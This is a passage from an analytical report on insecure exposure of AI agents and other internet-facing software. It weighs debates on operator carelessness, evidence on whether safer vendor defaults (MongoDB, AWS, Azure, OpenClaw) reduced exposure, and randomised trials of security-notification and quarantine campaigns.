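LeCun's claim was about the goals that designers choose, not the accounts that users connect, but he similarly reasoned that people won't make the mistake because it would be stupid. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave Facebook itself as a counterexample, since it had told a system used by billions of people to maximise clicks and later had to change that goal. LeCun had cited the same change as evidence that companies correct their mistakes. He expected errors with AI, as with early airliners that lost wings, but thought an accidental catastrophe was unlikely.

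The Facebook example supports both Russell, who argued that such mistakes happen, and LeCun, who argued that people fix them. The evidence on whether people fix misconfigured software is not reassuring, because more than half of the open hosts that Karl and colleagues followed were still open after four weeks.

Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the discussion, asked how anyone could guarantee that "no single human will act stupidly", even if safeguards exist. He thought greed for power was a more likely motive than stupidity. His question is about everyone with access to the technology, and in a group that large, even very rare behaviour is almost certain to occur. For example, if a million operators have agents and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of connecting one recklessly, the chance that at least one does so is 99.995%.

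Some operators do deploy agent systems insecurely, so it is false that nobody would. Owners have put OpenClaw control pages containing their credentials on the internet, and one company exposed more than 5,000 customer records through an MCP server. These cases don't show that most operators would do the same.

### Slow adoption in high-consequence settings

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more careful reason to expect restraint. They argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

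Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for the delay. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to require a system to work reliably on less critical tasks before they give it access to consequential decisions. Their analysis excludes military AI.

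The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the essay looks only at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine the pace of change. A doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone, even though the hospital might spend years approving a sepsis tool. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

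Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such figures are weak evidence about risk, because even in medicine most tasks are mundane. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. They add that malpractice liability and professional codes discourage doctors from handing their decisions to AI.

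The surveys cover doctors asking chatbots questions, but neither measures how often doctors connect agents to patient records, which is what matters to the clinic. Still, the point about bypassing institutions applies strongly to personal agents. A doctor could install OpenClaw on a laptop and connect it to a work mailbox without the hospital knowing, so hospital procurement rules can't slow this kind of adoption.

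Slow adoption reduces the number of agents in hospitals and utilities, but not necessarily the fault rate of each one. The clinic has already decided to deploy an agent, so other clinics' caution doesn't protect its records. The first organisations to adopt agents in a cautious field may be less careful than the rest, although they could also have the best technical staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent writing puts less weight on slow adoption as a protection. In May, they wrote in their newsletter that slow diffusion explains why AI's effects on jobs are gradual (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. For the clinic, this means attackers may adopt AI long before the people who maintain its network do.

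In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, while AI capabilities improve quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience includes preparing for unforeseen failures, and a planner who trusted operators to always be careful would have less reason to do that.

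Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) see less restraint in critical services. *Load-Bearing*, their December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can safeguard it. It compares them to the utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting attacks ever since. The comparison suggests that a sector can be slow to adopt a technology and still connect it unsafely. It doesn't give a rate of insecure deployment for agents, because the paper covers AI in general, from fraud detection at banks to control systems at power companies.

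### "Someone will", "most will" and "this operator will"

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different predictions as one. One is that *someone* will connect an agent to a sensitive system without basic protection. This is no longer in doubt, and a government or a vendor responsible for millions of users has to plan for it.

No one has shown that *most* operators of sensitive systems will deploy them insecurely, and the little evidence available suggests otherwise. A majority of exposed MCP servers required a login, even when the count wasn't limited to sensitive systems. A fair estimate would need a list of sensitive deployments that includes the private ones, which no scan can provide.

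Whether this operator will deploy its agent securely depends partly on those rates and increasingly on what the operator has done. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and their main opponents agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems. Many operators would no doubt say the same, so good intentions are weak evidence. The clinic's manager would learn more by asking who tested the server's login, from where, and when.

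## Whether safer defaults reduced exposure

Karl and colleagues found far fewer open installations among products with safe defaults, but those products also differed in who used them and why. A better test is to follow a single product after its vendor changes the default and measure how exposure changes among new deployments, existing deployments and overall.

### MongoDB's switch to local connections

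Early versions of MongoDB were open by default, and a user reported the problem to the developers in February 2012. According to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!*, the developers took a little over two years to make new installations accept connections only from the same machine, and they kept issuing updates to an older version with the old setting until April 2015. Shodan's founder, John Matherly, wrote the post in July 2015 after finding nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases.

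Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reports that Matherly counted again in December and found at least 35,000 exposed instances, though he had thought the new default might gradually solve the problem. At least 12% of the instances ran version 3.0.6 or 3.0.7, which came out after the change.

The rise alone is weak evidence against the new default, because the published figures fell and then rose within a single year. Softpedia (2015) notes that other researchers had counted about 40,000 exposed servers in February. The version numbers are more troubling, because servers running those versions were supposed to be safe unless someone had opened them to outside access.

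Matherly suggested that deployers might have changed the setting without adding a firewall, or upgraded an old database and kept its old configuration file. Softpedia reported only the first explanation and concluded that administrators had opened their databases on purpose. But an administrator who upgraded in the ordinary way might not have known the database was open.

MongoDB's release notes for version 3.6 suggest a third explanation, that some servers whose users seemed to have overridden a safe default may never have had one. From version 2.6, servers installed from the official packages for the main Linux families accepted only local connections by default, but every other download kept the old default until 3.6. Someone could have installed version 3.0 from one of those downloads, changed nothing and ended up with an open database.

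Cloud hosting companies may also have contributed. Matherly suspected that they offered customers outdated copies of the software. Two years later, Security Affairs' *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks* reported that many hosts offered an easy installation that put the database directly on the internet. These installations used the host's default settings instead of the vendor's.

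### What happened to MongoDB afterwards

In May 2017 MongoDB announced that all its servers would by default accept connections only from the same machine. The change reached ordinary users with version 3.6 late that year. Later counts of open databases are much lower, though they come from different researchers. The table's counts for 2017 and 2020 are minimums because they include only databases that attackers had already held to ransom.

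| Date | Source | Open databases | MongoDB servers found | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Shodan | Nearly 30,000 | Not given | – |
| December 2015 | Shodan | At least 35,000 | Not given | – |
| January 2017 | Rapid7 | At least 28,000 | About 56,000 | At least 50% |
| Mid-2020 | Cyware | At least 22,900 | About 49,000 | At least 47% |
| January 2026 | Morag | 3,100 | Over 200,000 | About 1.5% |

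Cyware's *Hacker Left Ransom Notes on 22,900 Exposed MongoDB Databases* reports the 47% figure for 2020, which I used to calculate that year's total. The latest figures come from *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026), which describes a search of Shodan on behalf of the security company Flare. That search found about 91% fewer open databases than Shodan counted in December 2015.

The timing is consistent with the safer default reducing exposure slowly. At least 22,900 databases were still open more than two years after version 3.6, and most of the fall came later. But years of ransom attacks may also have persuaded owners to close their databases, and hosting companies may have improved their own installations. No group of similar databases kept the old default, so we can't work out how much each cause contributed to the fall.

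A low count from another recent study doesn't confirm that exposure fell, because the study probably missed many open databases, especially those that attackers had not reached. *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers found only 3,532 exposed MongoDB systems in five years, 3,525 of them with ransom notes. Morag found nearly as many open databases in a single search, and only 46% of those had been wiped.

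Some deployers still use software images that override MongoDB's safer default. Morag found 763 ready-made container images on Docker Hub, a public image library, that make MongoDB accept connections from any address. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. A database run from one of these images becomes exposed when somebody forwards a port to it. Visitors can then connect without a password, because MongoDB's new default restricted the network address but left the login optional.

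### Blocks on public cloud storage

AWS customers store files in *buckets*, which have always been private unless the owner grants public access, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*. In 2018 AWS added Block Public Access, a setting that blocks public access even if the owner grants it by mistake. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) explains that this setting was already the default for buckets created through the AWS website. In April 2023, AWS began making it the default for new buckets created with programs or scripts too, and the change had reached every region by 28 April, as AWS (2023) announced. The change did not affect existing buckets.

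Microsoft made a similar change for Azure storage accounts created after November 2023. Datadog's yearly reports show what happened among its customers on both services.

| Data from | AWS buckets with the block | Public AWS buckets | Public Azure containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52% | – | – |
| 2023 | 73% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 2024 | 79% | 1.48% | 2.6% |
| 2025 | Levelling off | – | 1.3% |

On AWS, the block on public access spread quickly, but the share of public buckets hardly changed. Most buckets were already private, and adding the block to a private bucket raises coverage without making any public bucket private. The new default did not change the buckets that were already public, which matter most. Owners can also remove the block from a new bucket they want to make public, perhaps to hold images for a website.

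As a rough calculation, suppose the customers had 1,000 buckets in 2023, of which 730 had the block and 15 were public. If the share with the block rose to 79% only because customers created new buckets, they must have created about 300. If none of the new buckets were public, the public share would have fallen to about 1.2%. For the share to stay at 1.48%, about four of the 300 must have been public, which is nearly the same rate as among the old buckets.

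That would mean the new default had little effect on how many buckets became public, though it may have changed which ones did. The same number of public buckets is less worrying if their owners removed the block on purpose than if somebody opened them by accident. But customers may instead have added the block to old private buckets, and then we could learn little about new buckets from the figures. Datadog's reports give a single public share for buckets of all ages, so they can't show which explanation is right.

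The early jump in coverage also came too fast for the new default to explain all of it. Coverage rose by about 20 percentage points in the year to October 2023, when the default for scripts was at most six months old, and by only 6 points in the year after. Datadog also credits wider awareness and the many published breaches. In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reports that the growth in coverage was levelling off by 2025 and points out that buckets created before April 2023 still lack automatic protection.

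Azure's results look much better, with the share of public containers (Azure's equivalent of buckets) roughly halving in each of the two years. Datadog concludes that secure defaults are "extremely powerful" once they exist. The default probably helped, but new containers alone could have produced the first halving only if the total number of containers nearly doubled in a year, even assuming none of the new ones were public. The new default existed for only about ten months of that year. Some owners probably closed old containers too, or Datadog's mix of customers changed.

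Azure may also have had more accidental exposure to prevent, since it started at 5% and had no default blocking public access. AWS had blocked public access by default for buckets made on its website since 2018, so many of its remaining public buckets may be public on purpose.

General awareness is unlikely to explain the whole fall on Azure, because over the same year the share of Google Cloud virtual machines with sensitive permissions through a default account fell only from 37% to 33%. The comparison is imperfect, since reducing a machine's permissions can break the program that runs on it, while closing a forgotten container usually breaks nothing.

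### AWS's protected metadata service

An AWS virtual server, or *instance*, can use a fixed internal address to look up information about itself, which can include temporary credentials for the owner's AWS account. An attacker can sometimes trick a web application on the instance into fetching these credentials and passing them on. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* cites the breach at the bank Capital One as a well-known case of this technique.

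In November 2019 AWS introduced a second version of the service, IMDSv2. It requires a program to open a session and send additional information with its request, which an application that an attacker has tricked into making a request usually can't do. The old version still works, so an instance is protected only if its owner *enforces* IMDSv2 by switching the old version off.

| Data from | All instances that enforce it | Recently launched | Over a year old |
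|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| 2023 | 21% | 31% | 13% |
| 2024 | 32% | 42% | 10% |
| 2025 | About 50% | – | Still behind |

For more than three years, AWS left customers to decide whether to enforce IMDSv2, and by 2022 only 7% of instances enforced it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) describes how the defaults then changed in stages. In March 2023, AWS released a version of its Linux system that enforced IMDSv2. In November, it began enforcing IMDSv2 on instances launched through the quick-start page of its website, and it planned to do the same for new instance types in mid-2024. In March 2024, it let customers make enforcement the default for all their new instances, but the setting was off by default and customers had to enable it separately in each region (AWS, 2024).

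A customer who used a script to launch an older system image could miss all of these changes, which helps explain why 58% of newly launched instances still did not enforce IMDSv2 in September 2024. A company may offer many ways to create the same resource, and a safe default in one does not protect people who use another.

Datadog found that 70% of instances had used only the new version for two weeks, so their owners could apparently have turned off the old one without breaking anything. Two weeks might be too short to catch a program that runs once a month, but many owners still seem to have left the old version on more because nothing prompted them to change it than because they feared breaking something.

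The difference between 42% and 10% also exaggerates what the newer defaults achieved. Instances that run for only a few weeks are often created automatically from a maintained template, while a five-year-old instance may be one that staff are afraid to restart. Recently launched instances were already ahead of older ones in 2023, before most of the defaults changed. The rate for instances over a year old fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, possibly because owners replaced their better-run servers and kept the neglected ones.

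Company policy also mattered. In 2024, 23% of organisations enforced IMDSv2 on all their instances and 22% enforced it on none. Organisations enforced it on an average of 47% of their instances, but only 32% of all instances had it enforced, so organisations with more instances tended to enforce it on a smaller share of them.

### Why old systems lag

A new default usually reaches a population of systems only as deployers replace old ones. Suppose that a share *o* of the old systems is unsafe, a share *n* of the new ones is unsafe, and deployers replace a share *r* of the systems each year. After *t* years:

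unsafe share = *o* × (1 − *r*)ᵗ + *n* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ]

In a hypothetical product, 60% of old systems and 5% of new ones are unsafe. If deployers replace 80% of systems a year, the unsafe share falls to about 7% after two years. If they replace 20% a year, with the same default, it is still 40% after two years and 23% after five.

The formula assumes that every system is equally likely to be replaced. Owners tend to replace the systems they know about, so a forgotten database with no password may stay in use long after better ones are replaced. The decline would then be slower than the formula gives, and the last few per cent could take a very long time to disappear.

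An update can bring a safer default to existing systems, but only where the owner hasn't already chosen a setting. When MongoDB 3.6 began to listen only locally by default, upgrading changed the behaviour for owners who had never chosen an address, but not for those whose configuration file named every address. Similarly, when Claude Code switched its default to auto mode, users who had already chosen a starting mode kept it.

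### OpenClaw's login requirement

OpenClaw's developers changed their default within weeks of the program becoming popular, when it was still called Clawdbot. Before the change, the program would not start on a non-local address without a login, and its set-up wizard created a token. But an owner who skipped the wizard could run the Gateway on the local address without any login, and a misconfigured proxy could then let strangers in.

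The change, recorded as Clawdbot's *fix: require gateway auth by default*, followed release 2026.1.24-3. The program had previously treated a missing login setting as "none". It now treated it as "token" and refused connections until the owner had created a token. Because the new code changed the meaning of a blank setting, it protected existing installations as soon as their owners updated. It also locked out anyone who had relied on the old behaviour, which vendors of older products have often been unwilling to do to their customers.

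The developers then removed the option to run without a login, in a breaking change titled *fix: harden gateway auth defaults*. They later restored it as a setting that owners must choose explicitly, according to OpenClaw's *Security: default gateway auth bootstrap and explicit mode none*. That setting works only on a local address. According to its documentation, OpenClaw also rejects blank passwords and the example passwords in its own guides.

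No published count shows whether the safer default reduced exposure. Measuring that would require comparing the share of reachable control pages that strangers could access before and after the change. The published counts include pages that require a login, so their rise between January and March 2026 does not show that the new default failed. Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of open pages before the change, which provides a rough baseline, but nobody repeated the search in the same way.

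### Ollama and the MCP standard

Ollama's default address was already safe on an ordinary computer, so there is no change of default to evaluate. But that default protects only people who use Ollama on one machine. If someone changes the address so that a second machine can connect, Ollama doesn't require a login. Most of the reachable Ollama servers that Hou and colleagues sampled answered requests from anyone.

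The MCP standard has covered logins since March 2025, but even after the July 2026 revision, it lets deployers decide whether to require them. This makes the safe choice easier but doesn't make it the default. The default depends on the software used to build the server.

The later survey by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the standard had some influence. Few of the servers that used OAuth, the type of login the protocol adopted, could have followed the protocol's rules before those rules existed. But about two in five servers still offered their tools to anyone, and without a comparable survey from early 2025 we can't tell whether that share had fallen. Some servers may have switched from a fixed key to OAuth, which would improve their login without reducing the number of open servers.

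### Laws against default passwords

Two governments have written safer defaults into law. California's Senate Bill 327, in effect since 1 January 2020, requires makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. If a device has a login that works from outside the local network, its maker can meet the requirement by giving each unit its own password or by making the user create one before first use. Under the United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, passwords on consumer devices have had to be unique to each product or chosen by the user since 29 April 2024.

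These laws address a fault that attackers have often exploited, including the group that used default passwords to break into Unitronics controllers at US water utilities. But they don't reduce exposure in the strict sense, since a camera with a unique password can still be on the public internet. They also apply only to newly sold products, so a device bought in 2018 keeps its shared password until the owner changes it or throws the device away, and people may keep a router or camera for many years.

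No study covered here measures what either law achieved. A good evaluation would test devices sold before and after the law came into force, both inside and outside the jurisdiction. Even that could miss much of the effect, because a manufacturer that changes a product for California may sell the same version everywhere, so devices in the comparison countries would improve too.

Neither law covers most of the faults in AI agents. Both apply to physical devices, while OpenClaw, Ollama and most MCP servers are programs that people install on general-purpose computers. The UK rules cover only consumer products, so they also exclude industrial controllers.

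### When a safer default works

The difference between these cases comes partly from how quickly systems were replaced and partly from what happens when a deployer needs something the default forbids. The table compares how hard each default is to undo.

| Safe default | How a deployer undoes it | Effect on existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB 3.6 listens locally | One line in the configuration file | Applies on upgrade if the owner never set an address |
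| AWS blocks public buckets | A separate request that needs its own permission | None |
| AWS enforces IMDSv2 on some new instances | A setting, even while the instance is running | None |
| OpenClaw requires a login | An explicit "none" setting, which works only on a local address | Applies on update if the owner never set a login |

Defaults are most likely to last when few people have a reason to change them. Most programs on AWS instances already used the new metadata service, so enforcing it required no changes from their owners. Inertia also preserves unsafe defaults, as with the 97% of Azure organisations that kept automatically created AI keys. When a safe setting blocks ordinary work, people look for a way to turn it off, as some Jupyter users did when notebooks began to require a password.

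Making a safe default harder to override helps, but it can't replace a workable alternative. AWS requires customers to take a separate step to make a bucket public, so a single mistaken policy can't expose data. MongoDB made its default much easier to override. Version 3.6, which introduced the default, also added an option that opens the database on every address at once. The release notes include a warning to secure the database first, but the program does not check whether users have done so.

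A new default could reach most agents quickly, and sooner than it would reach most older software, because people update personal agents often and many MCP servers disappear within days. But people install agents to reach their files and accounts from wherever they are, so a default that simply forbids remote access will push users to override it.

OpenClaw's rule for non-local addresses avoids that conflict. The owner can open the Gateway to other machines, but it won't start on a non-local address until it has a login. If MongoDB followed the same rule, the 763 container images that Morag found wouldn't start until somebody set a password.

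## Whether warnings, quarantine and official pressure reduced exposure

A safer default mainly protects systems installed after the change. Somebody usually has to intervene to protect a system that is already exposed. A researcher can write to the owner, an internet provider can cut off the connection, or a government agency can press the vendor to act.

Campaigns like these often report the share of systems that owners fixed after a warning. That share exaggerates the warning's effect, because some owners would have fixed or switched off their systems anyway. Careful researchers therefore leave some owners unwarned until the end of the study, as a *control group*, and subtract that group's rate from the warned group's. In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets a warning, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

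### Emails about vulnerable websites

*Hey, You Have a Problem* reports an experiment from January 2016 in which Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues randomly divided 44,790 websites with security flaws into five equal groups. They emailed the first group at standard addresses such as "webmaster" or "info", and the second at the address in the domain's registration record. For the third and fourth, they asked an intermediary to pass the warning on, either the company hosting the site or a body such as a national computer emergency response team (CERT). The fifth group was the control. They sent two reminders and checked the sites for about a month.

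At the end, 74.5% of the sites were still exploitable. The control group shows how little of the improvement came from the emails.

| Type of flaw | Fixed after a warning | Fixed in the control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in WordPress | 25.8% of 35,092 sites | 23.3% of 8,773 sites | 2.5 points |
| Flaws specific to one site | 12.6% of 740 sites | 2.2% of 185 sites | 10.4 points |

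WordPress already had updates for its flaws, and 1,134 sites in the control group moved to a safe version during the month. The site-specific flaws had no ready-made update, and the sites' owners probably didn't know about them. A missing login is more like a site-specific flaw, since an ordinary update doesn't add one. The 10.4-point figure is slightly too high because nine of the sites shared one faulty script, which its supplier repaired, and all nine happened to be in the notified groups.

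Each warning email linked to a full report, but recipients opened only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports (5.8%). About 40% of the opened reports led to a fix, or about 2.3% of all reports. That is close to the 2.5-point effect on the WordPress sites, so the main obstacle seems to have been reaching people who could act on the warnings rather than persuading them.

The obstacles depended on where the warnings were sent. For half of the WordPress sites in the first group, every email bounced. Five hosting companies were responsible for 2,082 of the sites, and none opened a report. Ten of the 20 national CERTs acknowledged the warning but opened no reports. One hosting company threatened to sue the university.

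### Emails about industrial controllers

*Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) describes a similar trial, also from early 2016, that included 45,770 exposed industrial control systems. Li's team looked up who was responsible for each network and found 2,563 contacts. They wrote to some contacts directly, sent other cases to national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), asked US-CERT, the US government's team at the time, to distribute a third set, and left 657 contacts as a control group.

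Two days after the warnings, 6.8% of the contacts who had received a direct email had secured at least one system, compared with 1.7% when the warning went to a national CERT and 1.0% when it went to US-CERT. After two weeks, contacts who had received a detailed direct email were three times as likely as the control group to have secured at least one system. The US-CERT group did no better than the control group. One national CERT that should have heard from US-CERT told the researchers it had received nothing.

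Tripling a low rate of fixes still leaves most systems exposed. The trial also covered misconfigured firewalls, and at most 18% of contacts acted after its most effective message, about 11 percentage points more than without a warning. Most of those who fixed something did not fix everything. The effect faded within days, and a second warning a month later made no measurable difference.

Five of the contacts were responsible for systems that used a protocol designed for power grids, and after ten days none had fixed any of those systems. All five were internet providers, not the organisations that ran the equipment. Water utilities' controllers on mobile networks pose the same problem.

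### Letters about a legal duty

The largest effect in a randomised trial, about 47 percentage points, came from warning website owners about a privacy setting. Owners in Germany who use Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, are expected to turn on an option that shortens visitors' IP addresses. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, found that 12.7% of about 1.3 million German sites had not done so. In an experiment on 4,754 of these sites, 56.6% of the owners they warned had fixed the problem after two months, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

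Each warning was a letter or email from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. It described the fault as a privacy problem, a breach of the law, or a breach that could bring a fine. Letters from the law group that cited legal duties had a success rate of 76.3%. Emails from the computer scientists about privacy had the lowest rate, 33.9%. The gap can't be attributed to the legal argument alone, because the medium and sender also differed. Letters also did better than email in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), a trial with 1,359 German website operators.

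Even the weakest version had an effect of about 25 points, ten times that of Stock and colleagues' emails about WordPress. Better addresses probably explain much of that. German law requires almost every website to publish its owner's contact details. Three researchers visited each site to copy them, and the team left out sites that had no page listing them. Someone who finds an exposed agent may have only an IP address.

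The fault was also unusually easy to fix, and Maass and colleagues chose it partly because owners had no reason to keep it. Almost a fifth of the owners who answered a survey hadn't known their site used Google Analytics. By contrast, an owner who has put an agent's control page online may use it every day.

### Hacked websites and the flood of spam

A more recent German experiment, *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a respected sender or a stronger warning helps. It involved 581 owners of websites that hackers had set up to send some visitors to fake shops. Between April 2022 and November 2023, each owner received an email and, if necessary, a reminder from a university, one of two hosting companies or Germany's federal CERT. The messages were neutral, warned of damage to the site's reputation, or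 warned that the host might block the site.

Within eight weeks, 42% of the notified owners had removed the hack. This figure overstates the effect of notification, since some of the 205 sites in the control group recovered too. The average time to a fix within the 56 days of observation is a fairer measure. It was 40 to 42 days for notified sites and 52 days for the control group. Neither the sender nor the wording of the notices made a significant difference.

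This evidence is weaker than that from the earlier trials because the researchers randomized the wording of the warnings but only partly randomized who received one. They never put schools, hospitals, doctors or lawyers in the control group because they thought it wrong to leave those groups uninformed. The hosting companies wrote only to their own customers.

Interviews with 42 owners who hadn't fixed their sites help explain the result. Fourteen could not recall receiving the message or said they hadn't, and eleven had read it but thought it was spam. One owner doubted that a federal office would check websites for free. Another decided that hiring a programmer to find the fault would cost more than building a new site. Eleven thought they had already fixed the problem, so a way to check the repair might have helped them.

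### Quarantine by an internet provider

An internet provider can make a warning almost impossible to overlook by quarantining the customer. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a European provider that did this to some of its customers. When these customers tried to visit any but a few exempt websites, they saw a page that explained the fault and how to fix it. They could leave quarantine by filling in a form about what they had done, by asking the provider's staff, or by waiting 30 days.

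The 1,688 customers had devices at home that answered certain requests from anyone on the internet. Attackers can use such devices to flood others with traffic, so the owner often suffers no harm and has little reason to act. The researchers counted a device as fixed if it was absent from every scan in January 2018, after three months of notices.

| What the customer received | Customers | Fixed | Still exposed |
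|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 247 | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Email | 169 | 75.1% | 24.9% |
| Both, on different days | 80 | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| Quarantine for a different fault only | 192 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 53.2% | 46.8% |

After quarantine, 87% of exposed devices were no longer exposed, but 53% disappeared from the scans even when customers received no notice. By this comparison, email added about 22 percentage points and quarantine about 33, which is 11 or 12 points more than email.

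The 53% is too high as a measure of repairs. Almost 30% of the customers who received nothing appeared in only one scan, and some were probably visitors who had brought a device to a friend's house. If we remove 300 of these single-scan customers from the 1,000 and assume that all of them had counted as fixed, the rate for the rest falls to 33% (232 of 700). The effect of quarantine would then be about 53 percentage points and the effect of email about 42.

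This correction also shows that the two groups were not alike, which weakens the study. Fewer than 1% of the notified customers appeared in only one scan. Çetin and colleagues regard the assignment as more or less random, because the provider sent notices only on Thursdays, to customers from Wednesday's scan. However, a device exposed for only one day had at most one chance to appear in a Wednesday scan, far fewer than a device exposed every day for three months.

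The comparison between quarantine and email is more reliable because the provider drew both groups from the same randomly ordered lists, filling its free quarantine places first and then sending emails. Quarantine did better by 11.5 points, with a margin of error from about 4 to 19 points.

The 192 customers whom the provider had quarantined for a different fault had the best results. Nearly all of them had a third service exposed, and a single change to the router often closes all such services.

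Quarantine might work by getting people's attention or by putting pressure on them, and attention seems to matter a lot. About two thirds of the quarantined customers released themselves through the form, which they could have done without fixing anything. Still, 86% of them fixed the device, compared with 90% of those who asked staff to release them.

About 16% of notified customers did not want to change their settings, including one who used the exposed connection to watch a security camera while away from home. About 11% complained about the disruption, and nine people threatened to leave the provider. Email produced roughly two thirds of the benefit with much less annoyance. The researchers did not calculate whether the remaining third justified the extra annoyance.

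Even customers who act may not take every step needed. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial with 177 customers who had a device infected with Mirai, malware that gets in through factory passwords. The provider asked them to take five steps, such as changing the device's password and restarting it. In a telephone survey, 92% of the notified customers said they had taken at least one step, but only 24% said they had taken all five. Taking all five raised the chance of removing the malware by 32%.

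### Campaigns without a control group

Some of the most impressive results come from campaigns that warned everyone, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. In 2013, researchers, CERTs and vendors began a campaign to secure time servers, which tell other computers the correct time and which attackers were using to flood victims with traffic. According to Çetin and colleagues, the number of servers open to this abuse fell by more than 92% in three months.

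The attacks were in the news at the time, and Stock and colleagues point out that a fairly small number of network providers could deal with the problem. Publicity can lead more people to fix their systems, even without a personal warning. In a controlled trial after the discovery of Heartbleed, a famous bug in encryption software, 39.5% of warned operators fixed their servers, compared with 26.8% of those who were not warned.

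The time server campaign also doesn't predict what a later one would achieve. In 2016 Li's team sent warnings about time servers and other systems that attackers were still using for the same purpose, and the warnings had no measurable effect. The earlier campaign had removed 92% of exposed systems, so the remaining owners were the hardest to reach and had presumably ignored or missed earlier warnings.

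Google's warnings about hacked websites show a similar pattern, though the owners had a stronger incentive to act. Li examined 760,935 cases from July 2014 to June 2015. Owners cleaned up 43.4% of the sites that Google only labelled as hacked in its search results. The share was 54.6% when browsers also blocked visitors with a warning page and Google emailed the registered contact. It was over 75% when the owner had signed up for Google's service for website owners and received a message there. People who sign up for such a service are probably more attentive, so the message probably doesn't explain the whole difference. More than 12% of the sites were hacked again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the harmful pages without fixing the weakness that let the attacker in.

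The effect of CISA's ransomware warnings is harder to judge. In 2023 the agency sent 1,754 notices about vulnerable systems that ransomware groups might attack, and it counted 852 of them (49%) as resolved because the owner had fixed, protected or disconnected the system. Much of that might have happened without the notices. About 46% of the open systems that Karl and colleagues followed went offline or became secure within four weeks, and 23% of the WordPress sites in Stock and colleagues' control group were fixed in about a month. The warnings may have prevented some serious attacks, but the 49% figure doesn't show how many of the repairs were made because of them.

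There is better evidence that a campaign to secure the control panels of US water utilities reduced exposure. In October 2024 Censys found more than 300 panels that anyone on the internet could view or operate without a login. It reported them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vendor, which worked together to secure them. By May 2025 fewer than 20 were still exposed.

The campaign probably caused most of the 93% fall in exposed water panels, because such a large fall in seven months is very unlikely to have happened spontaneously. The open systems that Karl and colleagues followed did disappear quickly, at 5% to 10% a week after the first few hours. At that rate, between 13 and 64 of the original 300 panels would have been left after 30 weeks, so the faster rate could explain the whole fall. But water utilities keep equipment for years, and the number of exposed Rockwell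 controllers, net of new ones, fell by only about 10% a year.

### Why some campaigns worked better

The table compares the effects found in the controlled studies, where the effect is the difference between the notified group and the group that received nothing. The studies differ in length and in the people they cover, so small differences between their effects mean little.

| Study | Fault | Action | Effect |
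|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues | Known flaws in WordPress | Email from researchers | 2.5 points |
| Stock and colleagues | Flaws specific to one website | Email from researchers | 10 points |
| Li | Best result for exposed controllers or firewalls | Detailed email to the network's contact | About 11 points |
| Çetin and colleagues | Exposed device at home | Email from the customer's provider | 22 points |
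| Çetin and colleagues | Exposed device at home | Quarantine by the provider | 33 points |
| Maass and colleagues | Missing privacy setting | Letter or email to the site's owner | 47 points |

The first requirement for an effective warning seems to be a working contact address. The two studies with the largest effects used addresses that customers had given to their provider or that owners were legally required to publish. But a working address isn't enough. Only two of the emails in Hennig and colleagues' experiment bounced, yet most recipients did not fix their sites.

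It also helps if one organisation can repair many systems or knows all the people who can, as with the water panels, which had a single vendor. An intermediary that only forwards messages is much less useful, as the hosting companies and CERTs in Stock and colleagues' trial showed. Hosting companies did send the warnings in Hennig and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers had arranged this with named staff beforehand.

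The third factor is a consequence for doing nothing. Emailed threats may have little effect, since the warning that a host might block a hacked site worked no better than a neutral message. Automatic consequences seem to work better. When browsers were about to stop trusting certain security certificates, about 90% of the website owners in one trial replaced theirs within 40 days, whether or not they had received a notice. The change was well known, and owners who ignored it would have lost visitors.

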